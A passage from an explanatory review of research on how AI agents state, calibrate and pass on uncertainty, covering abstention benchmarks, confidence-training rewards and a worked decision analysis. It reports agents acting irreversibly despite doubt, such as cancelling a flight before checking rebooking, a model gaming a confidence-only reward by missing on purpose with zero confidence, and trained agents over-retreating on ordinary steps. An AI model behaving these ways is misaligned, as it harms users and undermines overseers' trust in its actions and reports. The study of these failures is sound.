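These agents erred on the side of caution rather than clicking despite doubt. They still show that a signal in the hidden states can be quite accurate without determining what the agent does.

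Whether an agent calls a tool may have little to do with whether it needs one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a single verb in the request reliably reversed the decision. Models called a tool when asked to "write" something and replied directly when asked to "discuss" it. The surrounding instructions and tool descriptions made a call likely by default, and verbs of analysis made it less likely. If the same holds in the editor, an agent with the same doubt about the icon may click when asked to "shrink this project" and reply with an explanation when asked to "look at how to shrink this project".

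### Stopping too late

The order of an agent's actions can matter as much as whether it notices a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs in one detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, contradictory records or a tool that fails. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't exceed 25%.

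The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 scored below 50%. Models' skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to how well they chose when to abstain.

Liu and colleagues sort tools into those that look something up, those that verify something and those that change something. If an agent uses the last kind to carry out the critical action while expressing doubt about it, the benchmark records a failure. Some agents cancelled a user's flight before finding that they couldn't rebook as instructed, which left the user without a flight even though the agents reported the problem honestly.

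These agents called functions whose names, such as "delete_file", at least indicate what they will change. The agent in the editor can't sort its options as easily, because it doesn't know whether the film icon changes or destroys anything.

### Instructions that don't fit the screen

The closest evidence for computer-use agents comes from *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, September 2026), which introduces ConflictGUI, a set of phone screenshots with instructions that an agent should refuse to carry out. It contains two types of conflict. In an internal conflict, the instruction contradicts itself, for example by asking the agent to click Delete to save a file. In a context conflict, the instruction makes sense but doesn't fit the screen, for example by asking for a red icon when the icon is blue, or for the second product when the screen shows only one.

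The agent succeeds on a conflict only if it ends the task and reports failure. The researchers also tested each agent with a prompt telling it to check that the instruction was logical and matched the screen. The table gives the percentage of conflicts on which the agent stopped, without and with that prompt, next to its success rate on ordinary instructions without it:

| Agent | Ordinary instructions | Internal conflicts | Context conflicts |
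|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% → 50.6% | 1.1% → 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% → 58.5% | 11.5% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% → 47.0% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% | 5.2% → 23.8% | 5.0% → 23.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% → 0.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

Without the prompt, most agents stopped on fewer than one conflict in ten, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped on nearly a third of internal conflicts. With the prompt, GPT-5 stopped much more often and did just as well on ordinary instructions, so an agent can be ready to stop and still be useful. The prompt had almost no effect on AgentCPM-GUI, the best agent at ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues suspect that training agents specifically on interfaces emphasizes producing an action.

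Conflicts that emerged only after several steps were harder. In a small test of 50 such tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped in 2% without the prompt and 12% with it.

Low termination rates don't by themselves show that agents ignore doubt. Huang and colleagues give examples of two failures. Sometimes the agent never questions the instruction, and sometimes it mentions the conflict in its reasoning but acts anyway. Only the second failure involves acting despite stated doubt, and they don't report how often each occurs.

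In one example of the first kind, similar to the film icon, a user asked Qwen3-VL-4B to click a calculator's AC button to save the results. The agent clicked it, although AC normally clears the input. When the researchers prompted the same model to check the instruction and also steered its hidden states towards stopping, it wrote that AC clears the input and ended the task. It had evidently learned what the button does but hadn't used that knowledge. Asking an agent what a control does before it clicks might therefore prevent some errors that its unprompted reasoning doesn't reveal.

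Their combined method, ConflictGuard, steers a model only when its hidden state resembles those produced by conflicting instructions. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's termination rates to 84.2% on internal conflicts and 71.4% on context conflicts, with little loss on ordinary instructions. This suggests that the hidden states encode the conflict even when the agent acts. But some of the signal may come from odd wording. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given only the text of the instruction raised termination from 9.6% to 38.7% on internal conflicts and from 13.2% to 22.3% on context conflicts, even though recognising a context conflict should require seeing the screen.

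The benchmark is also rather strict. It doesn't count opening the mail app as a success when a user asks for the red mail icon and the only one is blue, even though the user has probably misremembered the colour and opening the app does no harm. It also doesn't count scrolling down when the second product isn't visible, though a sensible agent would do that before giving up.

The paper's example of acting against stated doubt is open to the same objection. A user asked for a 1024 × 1024 canvas in a drawing app. Qwen3-VL-8B noted that no option had that label and clicked "Square" to see whether it was the intended choice. The square canvas was 1920 × 1920, so the agent couldn't complete the task as requested. But clicking an option on an empty canvas was a reasonable way to find out more, provided that the agent then checked the size and told the user.

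### When clicking under doubt is reasonable

RiskEval's threshold can also favor acting despite doubt. At 70% confidence, acting is worthwhile as long as the harm from a mistake is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a success (0.7 ÷ 0.3). If clicking the film icon could at worst open the wrong dialog box, the agent should write "probably" and click. An agent that asked the user about every such icon would be acting on its doubt, but it would be very annoying to use.

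The calculation changes again if the click can be undone, because the agent then learns what the icon does. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that clicking is worth 10 if the icon compresses the media and −50 if it deletes them for good, and that asking the user is worth 8. At 70% confidence, an irreversible click is worth −8 on average. Now suppose that the agent can notice a deletion, restore the footage with Undo and then ask the user, which is worth 7 after the delay. Clicking is then worth

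0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1

This is more than asking straight away. The agent is equally unsure about the icon in both cases, so its confidence alone can't determine whether it should click.

But Undo might not work. If it fails with probability q, the value of clicking falls to

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × [(1 − q) × 7 − q × 50] = 9.1 − 17.1q

Asking is better when q is above about 6%. An agent that doesn't recognise an editor's icons should rarely be 94% sure how the editor's Undo command handles deleted media. Many editors can restore a clip to the timeline but not a file erased from the disk. Duplicating the project first may not help, because both copies may refer to the same media files.

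An agent usually does better to look for information that takes almost no effort to get. If a tooltip reveals what the icon does, the agent gets the 9.4 from the earlier example, minus a small penalty for the time spent hovering. That is better than even the reversible click as long as the penalty is less than 0.3. A menu entry with the same picture, or a help page, could also explain the icon. If none of these does and the agent can't confirm that the click is reversible, it should ask.

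To judge whether an agent acts sensibly on its doubt, an evaluator would have to vary the consequences of clicking an unfamiliar icon while keeping the agent equally unsure what the icon does. A careful agent would try the icon in a scratch project but ask before using it on the user's only copy of some footage. It would write "probably" in both cases.

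## Training agents to state their doubt and pass it on

Training can bring an agent's stated confidence closer to its success rate or to its internal confidence, or it can bring the agent's actions closer to its reasoning. These goals can conflict. Suppose an agent is internally 70% sure about unfamiliar icons but right about only 30% of them. Training on its success rate should teach it to state 30% confidence, while training on its internal confidence should teach it to keep writing "probably". Training it to act consistently with its reasoning should teach it to click whatever it wrote that it would click, however doubtful it was.

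### A reward for accurate confidence

HyperClick, a method that Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trains a model to follow each click with a confidence number. Every response has the same form, a position and then a number from 0 to 1 with three decimals. During training, the model responds to each instruction eight times, a program scores the responses, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is the sum of three rewards:

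- 1 if the response has the right format;
- 1 if the click lands inside the target's box;
- 1 − (stated confidence − target confidence)².

The target confidence is 0 for a click outside the box. Inside the box it follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, that equals 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges:

target = exp(−½ × [(dx ÷ σx)² + (dy ÷ σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the click's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, and σx and σy are a quarter of the box's width and height.

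If the film icon is a square with sides of 32 pixels, σx and σy are both 8. An agent that clicks 6 pixels to the right of the centre and states a confidence of 0.95 has a target of exp(−½ × 0.75²) ≈ 0.755. Its confidence reward is 1 − (0.95 − 0.755)² ≈ 0.962, and its total reward is about 2.96. If the click had missed, the agent would have received a confidence reward of only 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10, for a total of 1.10. If it had missed with a stated confidence of 0.10, its total would have been 1.99.

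When Zhang and colleagues used only the confidence reward, without the other two, accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 fell to 2.1%, because the model learned to click in the wrong place and state a confidence of 0, which earns the full reward. With all three rewards, a deliberate miss earns at most 2 and a hit earns at least 2.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the training cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.631 to 0.249. Much of this improvement came from a rise in accuracy, from 26.8% to 48.2%. If the model had kept its old stated confidence of about 90%, the higher accuracy alone would have reduced the error to about 0.42. After training, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 25 percentage points on average.

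Zhang and colleagues note that the target confidence isn't a probability of success. A click on the middle of the icon's edge works as well as one in the centre, but its target is only 0.135. If a model's clicks were spread evenly over the icon's box, all of them would hit, but the average target would be 0.36. They also tried a target of 1 for any hit and 0 for any miss, which would reward the model for giving its actual estimate of the chance of a hit. This version was slightly less accurate on ScreenSpot-V2 (92.7% against 93.7%), but they didn't compare the two versions' calibration.

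The method also does not show that the model is reporting an internal state when it gives a number. The reward depends only on the click and the number, so a model can earn it by learning which icons are easy to miss, as a probe can. In another test, the researchers inserted positions they had chosen into the response and let the model add the confidence. The numbers were high near the target and low elsewhere, so the model judges the position it is given, but a judge of clicks outside the model would produce the same pattern.

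The reward, like the click benchmarks, doesn't account for what the control does. Zhang and colleagues haven't extended the method to planning, where they expect overconfidence to matter more.

### Habits from before training

Reinforcement learning can only reward a confidence number that the model sometimes writes, and some models rarely write low ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models mostly stated a few high numbers, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

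For a simplified model that picks one confidence value from a list, they derive how strongly training pushes it towards each value:

push = probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the reward is minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The average reward is −0.6325 for stating 0.95 and −0.21 for stating 0.30. If the model states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.30 in the rest, the push towards 0.30 is about 0.004. If it stated each half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. An overconfident model is therefore slowest to learn the lower confidence values it most needs, because it rarely states them.

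Qwen3-8B showed this problem when it was trained with a calibration reward. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't improve, and it kept using few distinct confidence values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of maths problems than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a new confidence value halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 35 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.70, so each right answer gets 0.85 and each wrong one gets 0.35. These values still average 0.70, but the model also learns to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each confidence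 value, because 61% of the raw values were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With RLCR, it lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 on maths questions. On other questions, the ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 and the AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713. CalibSFT alone was less reliable. On the non-maths questions, it nearly halved the base model's ECE but lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

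All of these tests used text, and nobody has tried a similar first stage on clicks. It might reduce HyperClick's remaining calibration error, because HyperClick also started from a model that stated high confidence nearly every time.

### Hedges that match the model's own answers

Training a model to be faithful doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built their training examples entirely from the model's own answers to 5,654 factual questions. For each question, they:

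1. sampled ten answers from the model;
2. measured the confidence of each answer as the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it;
3. looked up a phrase for that confidence, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 or "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70;
4. had a second model work the phrase into the answer.

Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to write the hedge directly, without extra samples. To do the same for an agent, a developer would sample ten of its readings of the film icon. If six of the other nine matched a reading that the icon compresses the media, the training example would be "It is likely that this icon compresses the media", even if the icon deletes the media.

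The training raised the faithfulness score cMFG from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu3 8B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B. No model scored above 0.59 when it was only asked to hedge. OLMo2 13B did almost as well on two sets of questions that weren't in its training data (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and its answers kept nearly the same distribution of meanings.

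A model that always expressed 50% confidence could score 0.75, but OLMo2 13B used all nine phrases, from "impossible" in 33.9% of its answers to "certain" in 1.8%. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81, so putting the confidence into words wasn't the main difficulty.

Some of the hedges are odd. Asked about a film, OLMo2 13B answered that it was "unlikely" a certain man had directed it. The word matches the model's low confidence in its best guess, but the sentence reads as a denial. If an agent wrote "It is almost impossible that this icon compresses the media" and then clicked the icon, a supervisor would understandably be confused. For low confidence, "my best guess is compress, but I don't know" would be clearer.

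Training a model to state its doubt faithfully also preserves its confident mistakes. Eikema and colleagues accept this limit because they treat getting the answer right as a separate task for earlier training.

### A final score or a marker along the way

A hedge or number that comes after the answer may come too late to change it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared a confidence score given at the end with an `<uncertain>` marker that the model can write at any point in its reasoning. They describe both as ways for the model to express doubt it already registers internally. But the rewards used to train both depend on whether the answer is right rather than on whether the expressed doubt matches the internal doubt.

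For the final score p, the reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p equals q. At q = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1 earns 0.40, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of its wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Calibration varied across datasets. On the trivia set, the trained model was right 68.4% of the time, but its average confidence was about 48%.

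The rewards for the marker were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Writing the marker lowers the reward by 1.5 if the answer is right and raises it by 2 if the answer is wrong. The marker therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 2 ÷ (2 + 1.5), or about 57%. An agent that is 70% sure about the film icon would expect more reward for leaving it unmarked, although a 30% risk of deleting the footage is far too high. To make the agent mark anything below 95%, a developer would have to lower the reward for an unmarked mistake from −2 to −28.5.

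Before training, when the prompt alone asked for the marker, the model wrote it in about 46% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. After training, the figures were about 82% and 36%. The paper reports these as shares of all answers, which makes the coverage of mistakes look lower. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the untrained model wrote a final answer line in only 58.9% of its responses, so some of that gain probably came from better formatting.

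The first marker's main advantage for an agent is that it could appear anywhere in the reasoning. A harness could pause at the marker and have the agent look for a tooltip before it writes "so I'll click it". In the study, the equivalent step was retrieving evidence. The final score led to slightly more correct answers than the marker (41.6% against 40.9%) and triggered retrieval on fewer questions (48.1% against 61.4%). A baseline that always retrieved evidence got 28.4% right.

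Guo and colleagues compared the model's hidden states before and after each kind of training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when their geometry is identical. After training for the final score, similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer. After training for the marker, it fell steadily in the later layers, even though both kinds of training had changed the model's weights by similar amounts and in similar places. They conclude that training for the score sharpens a signal the model already had, while the marker requires a new internal state.

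Guo and colleagues also replaced single hidden states to see what the output depended on. Replacing the state at the confidence digit changed almost nothing, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning changed more. This fits the idea that the model gathers the information earlier and only reads it out at the end, though they call the evidence suggestive. The experiment doesn't show that the score matches any particular measure of internal confidence, because they never compared the two as Eikema and colleagues did.

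### Actions that follow from the reasoning

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* uses "faithful" in a different sense: the agent's response must be grounded in the screen and the instruction, and its action must match its reasoning. Neither requirement involves confidence. When the evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent should go back, go to the home screen or stop. Its list of actions doesn't include asking the user.

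The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on phone tasks that included traps. They made each trap from an ordinary step by covering or altering part of the screen, or by changing the instruction so that the original action no longer made sense. They first fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward weighted 85% for the right action and 15% for an action that matched the model's thought.

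The second stage scores each of eight responses relative to the group's average, so if all eight fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The researchers therefore add an imaginary reward of 0 and another of 1 to each group. If all eight rewards are 0, the average becomes 0.1, and training pushes the model away from all eight responses. If all eight are 1, the average becomes 0.9, and training reinforces them.

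Success on the traps rose from 13.9% to 71.2% after fine-tuning and to 80.2% after reinforcement learning, while success on ordinary steps rose from 60.4% to 65.6%. Rewarding consistency contributed very little, as the final agent would have scored 78.6% on traps and 66.4% on ordinary steps without that reward. Nearly all of the gain on traps came from training on them, since an agent trained without them reached only 16.8%.

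Every trap also had a system button as its right answer, according to the paper's appendix, so an agent could do well by pressing Back or Home whenever something looked wrong. The trained agent may have overdone this on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained it on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another, it handled traps far better than the base model, but its success on ordinary steps fell from 61.5% to 50.7%. When they swapped the two collections, it fell from 53.3% to 35.1%.

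Rewarding consistency could make doubt harder to detect. Vague thoughts earn a neutral score, while clear plans that the agent carries out earn more. If the scoring rules treat "probably the compress icon" as vague, training would encourage the agent to drop "probably". The consistency reward also raised the probabilities of the action tokens. The researchers take this as a sign of less speculative behaviour, but it may only mean that the action follows more predictably from the thought. In that case, the click's probability would be less useful to a supervisor trying to detect doubt.

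### From the planner to the grounding model

In many computer-use systems, one model plans and another finds the control on the screen. The planner may reason that the film icon "probably" compresses the media, then send the grounding model the instruction "Click the film icon", which leaves out that doubt. The grounding model returns the coordinates [1412, 86] and may rightly be 99% sure of them, because the icon is easy to find.

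Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the term "confidence laundering" for when one component passes on an uncertain decision as a plain command and the next component trusts it too much. They explain how the uncertainty is lost by comparing two planners. One might give three possible search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the other might give them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both send the first query. A component that sees only the query can't tell the two planners apart, however good it is at judging queries.

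To measure the loss, they gave 600 questions to a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a web search tool. They sampled 20 answers to each question and labelled the question uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A classifier then had to predict the label from what the model passed on:

| What the classifier received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
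| Answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states did best, and Shi and colleagues argue that agents should pass on this kind of "latent" record of their doubt. They also report that several models became less overconfident about another component's output when that output came with a signal of uncertainty.

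The experiment probably does not show that hidden states are better than numbers in general. The label comes from a single number, the semantic entropy of the 20 answers. Passing on that number would have allowed perfect prediction, so the weak result for scores shows only that the score tested was poor. A probe could also turn the hidden states into a number before the handoff, and the receiver would then need only that number.

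The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Under the paper's strict threshold, 79% of the questions were uncertain. If the classifier used the same threshold, it could have matched the accuracy of the text description by answering "uncertain" every time. The AUROCs don't have this problem, but they measure how well the classifier predicted disagreement among samples, not whether the answers were wrong. The experiment didn't include a second agent, so it also couldn't show whether one would make better decisions.

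Hidden states are also impractical for many systems because the two components must be able to exchange them, which rules out most commercial models. A human supervisor can't read them either, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary. A number or a sentence carries less information than a hidden state, but almost any component can use it. Of the two, only a sentence can show whether the planner needs a tooltip or a clearer instruction from the user.

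In the editor, the planner should pass its doubt to the harness, which can delay the click, rather than to the grounding model, which can only locate the icon. If the planner picks the right icon 70% of the time and the grounding model hits the chosen icon 99% of the time, the click has about a 0.7 × 0.99 = 69% chance of compressing the media. An outside rule like the one in RiskEval, set to block any action with less than a 91% chance of success, would block the click if given the 69% but allow it if given only the grounding model's 99%.
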